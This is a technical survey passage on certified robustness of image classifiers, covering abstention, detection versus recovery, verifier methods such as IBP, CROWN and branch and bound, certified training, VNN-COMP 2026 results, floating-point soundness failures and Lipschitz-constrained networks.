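Global robustness applies to all pairs of inputs rather than to particular images. In its simplest form, it requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same label. No useful classifier can meet this requirement, because a series of steps smaller than ε can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. If the label can't change at any step, both pictures get the same label.

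Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, solve this by letting the model abstain, written ⊥. The requirement becomes

if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, then F(x₁) = F(x₂) or F(x₁) = ⊥ or F(x₂) = ⊥.

The model gives no label in a strip at least ε wide between any two classes. A designer can add such a strip to any classifier by returning a label only if a verifier certifies that the label stays the same within ε/2 of the input. If two inputs within ε of each other both passed with different labels, the point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of each, so the classifier would have to give it both labels, which is impossible.

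In the three-pixel classifier, for example, changing every pixel by up to 0.02 can alter A's lead over B by at most 0.08, so the model should abstain whenever the two scores are within 0.08 of each other. An image labelled A then has a lead above 0.08, and an image labelled B has a lead below −0.08. Turning one into the other requires changing the lead by more than 0.16, and therefore some pixel by more than 0.04. Certifying each label against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel thus gives global robustness to changes of up to 0.04.

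This property covers every input, including ones no test set contains, but it does not guarantee correct predictions. Leino and colleagues note that a model can satisfy it trivially by always abstaining. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) uses the model's confidence instead of an explicit ⊥ to relax the requirement at some inputs. Most work on certificates remains local because, according to Lorenz and colleagues, useful global properties are difficult to find for complex networks.

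### Recovering the label or raising an alarm

Once a model may abstain, there are two things it could promise about an attacked image. Recovery means that it still returns the right label. Detection means that it returns either the right label or an alarm. Tramèr defines a detector as robust at x if

F(x) = y, and F(x′) ∈ {y, ⊥} for all x′ ∈ S(x).

The first half excludes a detector that rejects everything, since an alarm on an unaltered image counts as an error.

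Tramèr proves that detecting attacked images is easier than recovering their correct labels only by a factor of two in the size of the change a defense can withstand. A detector that is robust to changes up to ε can be used to classify an image z that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from a clean image x. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct. If it rejects z, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed because x is among them and the detector accepts x. Any image it finds is within ε of x, so the detector's label for that image is also the correct label for x. A similar construction turns a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2 into a detector robust to changes up to ε, though the detector may reject more clean images.

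Neither construction is practical, because searching a ball of inputs around an image is intractable for a deep network. Tramèr uses the result to test whether published claims are plausible. A detector that is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. He examined 14 published detectors that had no proofs, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Later attacks had completely broken many of these detectors. Results for detectors with proofs were consistent with the theory. One certified detector had a provable error within 3% of what the construction would give from the best certified classifier.

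A detector can catch every attack by flagging every image, so a detection guarantee is of little use without a limit on false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to flag every image that an ℓ2 change of at most ε has pushed into another class. On one standard CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.5, the detector also flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks. On ordinary pretrained networks, the proof covers only some of the attacks detected. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the detectors rejected every attack within the limit, but the proof covered between 62% and 82% of them.

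A guarantee can also rule out false alarms instead of missed attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier framework in which every flagged image is certain to be adversarial, but some adversarial images go undetected. The better choice depends on whether a missed attack or a false alarm does more damage.

For an alarm to be harmless, something else has to take over, and Lorenz and colleagues work out what that costs. If the model abstains on a share a of its inputs and a cruder system answers those, the average usefulness is

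u_total = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback.

If a person or a slower program answers them instead, quality holds up, but the average cost is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

An attacker who cannot change any label may still be able to overload the human reviewers by causing more images to be sent to them. Suppose the model needs 5 milliseconds per image and a reviewer needs 5 seconds. If 1% of images go to a reviewer, the average time per image is 55 milliseconds. If 30% do, the average is about 1.5 seconds, and a team hired for the first workload can't handle the second.

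The alarm does harm whenever the attacker wants the system to stop. A car that cannot read a sign may stop or hand control to its driver, and an access gate may refuse everyone it cannot identify. An attacker who wants to block a road or keep people out of a building can therefore succeed without causing a wrong label. In such cases, the threat model should list abstention among the attacker's goals, and only recovery defends against it. Whether a stopped car is safe depends on the traffic around it, which the later section on whole systems covers.

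### When the observed image may already be altered

All of these definitions start from the unaltered image x. A deployed system receives an image z, which may be x or an attacker's altered version of it, and cannot look up the original. A verifier can therefore examine only images near z. Such a check seems at first to prove the wrong thing, since a stable label at z gives no assurance if the attacker has already altered the image.

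It does prove something useful, provided the attacker keeps within ε:

1. By assumption, ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε.
2. The verifier proves that F(z′) = F(z) for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ r, where r is at least ε.
3. Distance is symmetric, so ‖x − z‖ ≤ ε ≤ r. The unknown original x is one of the images z′ that the proof covers.
4. Therefore F(x) = F(z).

If an input is certified, the original image x would have received the same label, even though the system has no access to x. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used this argument to detect attacks on unlabelled images. They wrote that a certified input cannot be adversarial, meaning that no permitted change has flipped its label, although the network "could still be predicting the wrong class". The procedure detects every norm-bounded attack but may also flag harmless images.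 Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe it as the standard use of a certificate, where the system returns the label if the input passes and abstains otherwise.

The third step needs care with other attackers. What the proof must cover is the set of all originals from which the attacker could have made z,

S⁻¹(z) = { x : z ∈ S(x) },

which Zargarbashi and colleagues call the inverse ball. For norm balls it is the same ball, now centred on z. It is also the same for patches, because if z differs from x only inside one region, x differs from z only inside that region. But a projector that can only brighten pixels has an inverse that only darkens them, so a proof about brighter versions of z would cover the wrong images. Rotations are awkward for another reason. Turning a digital image by 10° and back again does not restore the exact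 pixel values, so the rotated versions of z need not include x.

An attacker within the limit can still make the system abstain. If the attacker shifts each pixel of the toy image by 0.02 in the harmful direction, the lead falls from 0.10 to 0.02. The label is still A, but certifying z requires a lead above 0.08, so the system abstains. To rule this out, x must be safe up to 2ε. Every image within ε of z is within 2ε of x, so if MSR(x) exceeds 2ε, the label is also constant around z. Certified accuracy at ε, measured on clean images, therefore overstates how often a system that checks its inputs online will give an answer under attack. An answer is assured for the clean images certified at 2ε, if the verifier is precise enough to find the proof.

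The argument does not show that the label is right. If the classifier mislabels the unaltered x, z can be certified with the same wrong label. But whenever z is certified and its label is wrong, F(x) is the same wrong label, so the classifier would have erred without any attack. In the invented test set with a clean accuracy of 90%, an attacker within ε can therefore cause at most 10 labels in 100 to be both certified and wrong, because the classifier mislabels only 10 of the unaltered images. This limit holds as long as the permitted changes do not change the true label.

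The certificate also gives no protection against an attacker who exceeds ε. We can't tell from z alone how far it is from x, so the certificate looks the same whether or not z is within ε of x.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a cheaper and weaker promise. Writing cert(z) = 1 if a quick check approves z and 0 otherwise, they guarantee

E[ 1{F(z) ≠ F(x)} · cert(z) ] ≤ α.

On average, the check will approve a label that the attacker has changed for at most a share α of inputs. In an ImageNet test with α = 5% and an ℓ2 limit of 0.14, this method needed 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000, but the share of approved images fell from 70% to 56%. The guarantee assumes that the original images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and it does not hold separately for each class or input. An attacker who is free to choose the original image can look for ones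 on which the check fails.

### Whether certificates provide security

Cullen and colleagues hold that certificates, as researchers now present them, do not make a model secure. Their Theorem 1 is that a certificate of size ε may belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence gives no information about whether anyone has attacked the image. They illustrate this with a classifier that returns the same class, with an expectation of 0.75, for every input. Every input receives a certificate, but the certificates are useless because the output does not depend on the image.

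The theorem is true, and it does not conflict with the symmetry argument because the two address different questions. Given a limit on the attacker, a certificate establishes that no alteration changed the label, though it cannot reveal whether someone altered the image. Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to stay within ε in the certified norm. For most purposes, a constant prediction is what matters, since an altered stop sign does no harm if the system reads it exactly as before. Lorenz and colleagues, by contrast, overstate what a certificate shows when they write that it can guarantee that nobody manipulated the input.

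The constant classifier is a weaker example than it looks. Its certificates are correct, since no attacker can change its labels. The labels are worthless, but clean accuracy already shows this. With ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy and certified accuracy are both 10%. The example does count against reporting the share of images that are certified, whether or not they are classified correctly. Lorenz and colleagues use such a measure and note that it can exceed the accuracy.

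Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable and actionable information a certification method now provides is the absence of a certificate. For an attacker limited to ε, this seems backwards. A certificate lets the system use the label with no more risk of error than the clean error rate, whereas a missing one may mean an attack, an unaltered image near a boundary, or merely a loose estimate by the verifier. Their conclusion is more convincing when the deployer has no reason to believe the attacker will stay within ε. An attacker who exceeds ε may reach a region where the wrong label is stable, and the certified radius then measures how far the image can change and still keep that wrong label. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help such an attacker by showing where searching is pointless, and they advise showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.

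The charge of "security theatre" is about how people understand the word "guaranteed". A deployer who thinks it covers every attack may see no need for other protection. Cullen and colleagues answer two objections to this charge. The first is that partial protection is still an improvement. They agree, but expect the appearance of proof to breed complacency and draw effort away from other measures. The second is that certificates are currently meant for technical users, so explaining them to everyone else can wait. They respond that non-technical decision-makers will also rely on these claims and may overestimate them. They offer no survey of deployers to support this prediction about behaviour. It is plausible enough to justify their request that every certificate come with a clear account of its threat model and limits, but the certificates are still true within those limits.

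In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (AAAI 2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues obtained large certificates for wrong labels. They state that this "does not invalidate the certificates produced", and the distances in one of their examples show why. The original image has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.40 and the altered image one of 1.23. Certified balls around images with different labels cannot overlap, so the two images must be more than 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 apart. Leino and colleagues prove this for equal radii ε, where the distance must exceed 2ε. The alteration had a size of 4, which put each image well outside the other's ball. The original's certificate excluded only attacks of up to 0.40, and the altered image's certificate excluded only originals within 1.23 of it.

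## Proving that no bounded pixel change alters the output

A verifier works with the margin m(x′), the lead of the correct class over the highest-scoring other class. The label is correct throughout the perturbation set if

min over x′ ∈ S(x) of m(x′) > 0.

Any proven positive lower bound on this minimum is a certificate. The methods in this section all compute lower bounds, but differ in how close the bound comes to the true minimum and how long it takes to find.

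Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, which alternate affine layers with the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, and ReLU then sets every negative result to zero. The worst case of a weighted sum is easy to find, as the three-pixel classifier showed, and the difficulty comes from the kink in ReLU at z = 0.

Suppose that two pixels both have the value 0.5 and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Each then lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Let the margin be

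m = 0.3 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At most one of the two ReLU terms can be positive, and their sum is the absolute difference between the pixel values. That difference is at most 0.2, so the true minimum is 0.1 and the label is safe. This is obvious with two pixels, but in a network with thousands of units, a program has to work through the layers.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, replaces every number in the network by a range. If the inputs of an affine layer lie between l and u, its outputs lie between

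W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and b the constants. ReLU turns a range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. For the example this gives:

1. Both pixels lie in [0.4, 0.6].
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and so does x₂ − x₁.
3. After ReLU, both terms lie in [0, 0.2].
4. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

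The bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that the output is unchanged, but it doesn't show that an attack exists either. The two ReLU terms can't both reach 0.2, because x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂. IBP still counts this case because it tracks the range of each term separately. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

IBP is attractive because it takes little compute. For a network with l layers of width w, Li and colleagues put the computation on the order of lw², the same order as running the network once.

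### Linear bounds

CROWN, which Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the connection by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. If the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over that range. If the range doesn't cross zero, no approximation is necessary, because ReLU(z) is then simply z or 0.

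In the example l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.1. Both ReLU terms reduce the margin, so the lower bound on the margin uses the upper line for each:

m ≥ 0.3 − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1] − [0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1] = 0.1.

The pixels cancel, and the property is proved. Here the bound even equals the true minimum.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the unit lowers the margin and its lower line if the unit raises it, then substitutes the affine layer beneath, and continues until only pixels remain. This gives a weighted sum of pixels, and finding its minimum over the permitted ranges again takes one line of arithmetic. The method also needs l and u for every hidden unit, which can come from IBP or from a backward pass starting at that unit. Li and colleagues give a time complexity of order lw³ for methods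 of this family. That is still fast enough for use at run time, which the later section on whole systems discusses.

Straight lines are not always enough. Take the same two pixels and a different margin,

m₂ = 0.12 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1).

The margin's true minimum is 0.02, reached whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by 0.1 or more. The second ReLU raises the margin, so the bound replaces that ReLU with a line that never lies above it, and the line's slope α is a free choice. A slope of 0 gives a bound of −0.08, a slope of 1 gives −0.18, and the best slope, 0.5, gives −0.03. The α-CROWN refinement searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, but no slope proves this property because even the best bound is negative.

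### Branch and bound

The remaining option is to divide the problem into cases. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ is enough to prove the first example, even with plain intervals. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the two terms swap roles and the bound is the same. Every permitted image falls under one of these cases, so no permitted change alters the label.

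The same split proves the harder property. If x₁ ≤ x₂, both ReLU terms are 0 and m₂ = 0.12. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU equals x₁ − x₂ exactly, and a lower line of slope 1 for the second gives

m₂ ≥ 0.12 − (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) = 0.02.

Branch and bound systematically checks whether any allowed pixel change alters the output. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set and stops if the bound is positive, since this proves the property. It also runs attacks, which refute the property if they find an image with a negative margin. If neither succeeds, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input can have either sign, splits the problem into the two cases and repeats the process on each. Once every sign is fixed, the network is an ordinary weighted sum on that piece, and linear programming finds its exact minimum. Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic,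 the procedure always reaches the right answer.

Splitting on the signs of k undecided units can produce 2^k pieces, which is over a billion for k = 30. The method is practical only because good bounds settle most branches long before all the signs are fixed. The program α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds using tuned slopes (the α) and a second set of parameters (the β) that account for the sign constraints of each branch. It processes many branches at once on a graphics processor. Other verifiers translate the network into a mixed-integer program or a logical formula and pass it to a general-purpose solver.

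### Soundness, completeness and hardness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property. IBP and CROWN are sound but incomplete, as the two failed proofs above illustrate, while branch and bound on a ReLU network is sound and complete. Completeness is useless without soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that a program that searches for adversarial images and answers "proved" whenever it finds none is complete, because it declares every true property proved, but it also declares false ones proved.

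Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that anyone with an adversarial image can check it by running the network once, and that ReLU networks can encode any problem whose solutions are quick to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes test networks that encode logical formulas in this way.

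A ReLU network can encode a logical formula. Suppose the inputs a, b and c stand for true (1) or false (0). The clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in every other. An attacker might choose fractions between 0 and 1, so the network also computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and does the same for b and c. For a longer formula, the network adds up the terms for every clause and input. The total can reach 0 only if some assignment makes every clause true, so a verifier that proves the total is always positive has proved that the formula has no solution.

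Because verification is NP-complete, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on all ReLU networks unless P = NP. The 2^k pieces are the worst case for one known algorithm, and NP-completeness does not rule out another that takes less than exponential time. For incomplete methods, Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius of at least some fixed fraction of the true one.

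These results concern the hardest networks anyone could construct. A designer chooses the network, and can choose one that is easy to verify.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Ideally, training would minimise the average worst-case loss,

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and the loss L measures how badly the network does on one image. Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so every method approximates it. Adversarial training attacks each image and uses the loss on the attacked version, which can't exceed the true maximum. Certified training uses the loss at a provable bound on the margin, which can't fall below it.

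With two classes, the standard loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). In the first example, it is 0.554 on the unaltered image, where m = 0.3. An attack that finds the worst corner gives a loss of 0.644, and the interval bound m ≥ −0.1 gives 0.744. Training to reduce the last figure pushes the weights towards values that give a higher interval bound, so that a proof that needs little computation succeeds afterwards.

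One might expect tighter bounds to train better networks. The opposite happens, and De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoother and more continuous loss that loose interval bounds give. But intervals alone restrict the network so much that it classifies ordinary images poorly. Current methods therefore mix the two losses,

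(1 − λ) · L_attack + λ · L_IBP,

or use some variation on this, and rely on branch and bound for the final proof. Melis and colleagues varied λ between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered it, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy rose at first as well, then fell steeply once the interval term had become too weak to keep the network verifiable.

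The attack term can also draw on a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose behaviour the new one imitates. Melis and colleagues imitate its output probabilities in a method called AD-CERT, which produced their certified network described earlier, and De Palma's CC-Dist imitates its internal features. Melis and colleagues compare these figures for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
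|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |

SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, is well ahead in certified accuracy. Its architecture limits how quickly the outputs can change, an approach the next section explains. Such networks may be able to do better still, since De Palma notes that they also benefit from extra, artificially generated training images.

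Among the ReLU networks, years of refinement have added about half a percentage point to IBP's certified accuracy at this limit. The gain has mainly been in clean accuracy, which is still low. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher shows the same pattern as the one Melis and colleagues tested. It classified 78.16% of the unaltered images correctly, 23 points more than the CC-Dist network of the same architecture, but the verifier certified none of its first 500 test images with up to 600 seconds for each. The teacher was also more accurate under AutoAttack, at 41.62% against 36.80%, so most of the CC-Dist network's 23-point deficit seems to come from making it provable rather than from making it robust.

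How much accuracy a model loses in exchange for this guarantee depends heavily on ε, the maximum change allowed to each pixel. At ε = 2/255, AD-CERT reached a clean accuracy of 79.21%, about 9.5 points below its teacher's, and a certified accuracy of 65.08%.

Faster verifiers would help more when each pixel can change by at most 2/255 than when the limit is 8/255. Ladner and colleagues trained networks with a mixed loss and checked them with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. At 8/255, the standard network had 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy, and only 1.34% of the checks timed out. Even if all the images whose checks timed out were robust, certified accuracy would rise only to 36.8%. At 2/255, a wider network had 60.28% certified accuracy, and 14.33% of the checks timed out.

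### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs the leading verifiers on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2026 edition, whose results the organisers presented in July, had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in its main track.

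α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 points. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. A newcomer called Vibecheck came close, with 2,279 points and 3,108 properties settled. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answer from it. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed at some distance.

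Not all of the benchmarks concern images. α,β-CROWN did as follows on six that do:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
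| Indoor objects, small camera movements | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Binarised traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

"Unresolved" includes timeouts, errors and answers of "unknown". The organisers count timeouts separately only for the certified-training networks described above, where 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out. For the competition, they drew 60 properties of varying difficulty from that set, of which α,β-CROWN proved 27 and refuted 11. It also proved 66 of 72 properties of a much smaller version of the object detector YOLO. Those properties required that at least one box still identify the right object.

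A network's size predicts poorly how hard a proof will be. The tool proved every property it was given for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the properties unresolved for transformers two thousand times smaller. This is partly because some of the VGG-16 properties allow the attacker to change only one pixel, although others cover all 150,528 input values. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is.

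These shares are also not certified accuracies, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that basic CROWN could already certify, and the transformer benchmark also excludes images on which an attack succeeded. Because of this selection, the results show how much branching adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, used an attack followed by α-CROWN without splitting. It found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, as many as the winner, but proved none of the properties, while the winner proved 127.

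The traffic-sign result is discouraging for road vehicles. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. The networks tested store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory and energy.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner, but this result can't be accepted without further evidence. Under the rules, a proof counts as correct unless a competitor produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which counterexamples were easy to find. The designers themselves warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may be a real advance, but the organisers judged ten of its answers on other benchmarks incorrect.

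Another benchmark addresses this weakness by hiding known counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT received eight. Tools can be penalized for invalid counterexamples as well as for false proofs. A tool called Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer traced many of them to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it submitted.

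### When the proof is right and the program differs

The organisers also had to decide what counts as a counterexample. Verifiers reason about precise constraints, but computers run networks with rounded numbers, so the two can disagree close to a boundary. For 2026 they fixed one version of the software that runs the networks and judged every counterexample by its output. If an image violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it kept its points, but rivals that had proved the property held were not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdict reproducible but still dependent on the software.

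Szász and colleagues show that the same disagreement can undermine certificates. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits and a movable point. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2, so the computer has to round 2^53 + 1, and it rounds to 2^53. Hence, working from left to right,

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1.

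In real arithmetic both are 1. The order in which a system adds numbers depends on the processor, the software library and how many images the system handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order may also vary from one run to the next.

Suppose a verifier computes interval bounds in the second order. No step needs rounding, so it obtains the range [1, 1], which contains the real value. A system that adds in the first order outputs 0, which is outside the proven range. If the verifier had used the first order, it would have rounded outwards to [2^53, 2^53 + 2], subtracted 2^53 and obtained [0, 2], which covers both results.

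Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-valued network, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it runs. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness. If a system may add numbers in any order, then for some inputs and some order of calculation, the interval bounds miss an output that the system can produce. CROWN reduces to interval arithmetic in the simple sums used for the proof, so its bounds can miss the same outputs. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the verifier would still be analyzing the real-valued network instead of the one that runs. It is also hard to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

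To test existing verifiers, one study took a digit classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 and added a few extra units. These units add up constants whose sum depends on the number format or the order of addition, and under certain conditions they make the network output wrong labels. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. The study then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of them.

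All eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) failed the test based on number format. They also failed the hardest of three tests based on the order of addition, and passed the easiest. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed the middle one, and the other four failed it. Szász and colleagues regard those passes as luck, since their theory gives no reason to expect them. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are components of the tool that won the 2026 competition.

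In the hardest test, none of the eight computing environments the team tried triggered the network, so the failure that the verifiers missed there is possible but was not observed. More importantly, someone has to plant the extra units, which requires access to the weights before deployment. This is a different attacker from one who alters images. But the certificate was supposed to hold for those weights regardless of who chose them, and it doesn't hold on the running system.

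For a network without planted units, rounding errors are normally tiny. A margin of 0.1, as in the worked example, is far larger than errors in the seventh decimal place. Rounding errors are more likely to invalidate certificates with margins close to zero, and Szász and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers produced adversarial inputs by changing only the order of operations.

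They offer no practically sound verifier, but they mention fixed-point arithmetic as promising. It stores every number as a whole multiple of one small unit, so additions are exact in any order as long as the numbers stay within range. Multiplications still need rounding, but the error is bounded and a verifier can include it in its proof. A proof can also cover a running system that uses floating-point numbers, if the system always calculates in the same way and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. The certificate then applies only to that combination of hardware and software, and an update to either may invalidate it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on how quickly a network's outputs can change.

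## Networks whose outputs can change only slowly

A verifier analyses each image from scratch and runs out of time on some. If a designer knows in advance how fast a network's scores can change, certifying any image takes only a subtraction and a division.

Mathematicians call a limit of this kind a Lipschitz constant. A network's score function f has constant L in ℓ2 if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖2 ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖2 for all x and x′.

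The certificate follows in three steps:

1. Suppose that the top class leads by m and that an attacker adds a change δ to the image. The list of scores then moves by at most L‖δ‖2.
2. The most harmful movement of that size lowers the top score and raises the runner-up's score by the same amount, L‖δ‖2/√2. Together these cut the lead by √2 · L‖δ‖2.
3. The label therefore holds for every change smaller than m/(√2 · L).

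A network with L = 1 and a lead of 0.6 has a certified radius of 0.6/1.414 ≈ 0.424. This is slightly larger than 108/255 ≈ 0.4235, the largest of three radii that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10. For other norms, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) replaces √2 with 2^(1 − 1/p), which is 2 for ℓ∞, and measures L in the same norm.

The formula can understate the true radius, as it does for the three-pixel classifier. The classifier's scores, x₁ + x₃ and 2x₂ + 0.8, have constant 2, because a change to the middle pixel moves B's score twice as far. The lead of 0.10 then gives a radius of 0.035, but the nearest image with another label is 0.041 away. The radius is too small because the formula allows for both scores changing at the maximum rate, and A's score can't change that fast. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*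 explains that Leino and colleagues avoid this loss by computing a separate constant for the lead over each rival class. Here that constant is √6, and 0.10/√6 gives the true distance of 0.041.

### Why ordinary networks get tiny certificates

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has a constant equal to W's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. ReLU has constant 1. The product of all the layers' constants is an upper bound for the whole network. For example, if one layer stretches a change by a factor of at most 3 and the next by a factor of at most 2, together they stretch it by a factor of at most 6.

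The product of the layers' constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant, because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction most. For example, one layer might double the first of two values and halve the second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs give a bound of 4^10, or about a million. A lead of 0.6 would then certify a radius of only 0.0000004.

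A tighter estimate would not give most ordinary networks a useful guarantee, because their scores really do change fast. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 review of ten years of this research, compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a lead of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

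### Layers that preserve distance

Designers therefore build networks whose constant is 1 from the start. The main ingredient is the orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. For any change δ,

‖Wδ‖2² = δᵀWᵀWδ = δᵀδ = ‖δ‖2².

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. A stack of a hundred such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is exactly the bound given by multiplying their individual constants.

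The activation functions between the matrices also affect the certificate. ReLU turns both −0.3 and −0.1 into 0, so the difference between them disappears. After many layers, the scores may respond to the image much more slowly than the bound allows. The leads then shrink, but the certificate still divides them by √2. A common replacement, MinMax, sorts the values in pairs, turning (0.2, 0.7) into (0.7, 0.2). This only reorders the values, so small changes keep their full length.

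After an ordinary training step, a layer's weight matrix W would no longer be orthogonal. Early methods added a penalty that pushes W back towards an orthogonal matrix, but this makes W only approximately orthogonal, so it doesn't guarantee an exact Lipschitz constant. Most later methods compute W from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, and they must repeat this computation for every layer at every training step.

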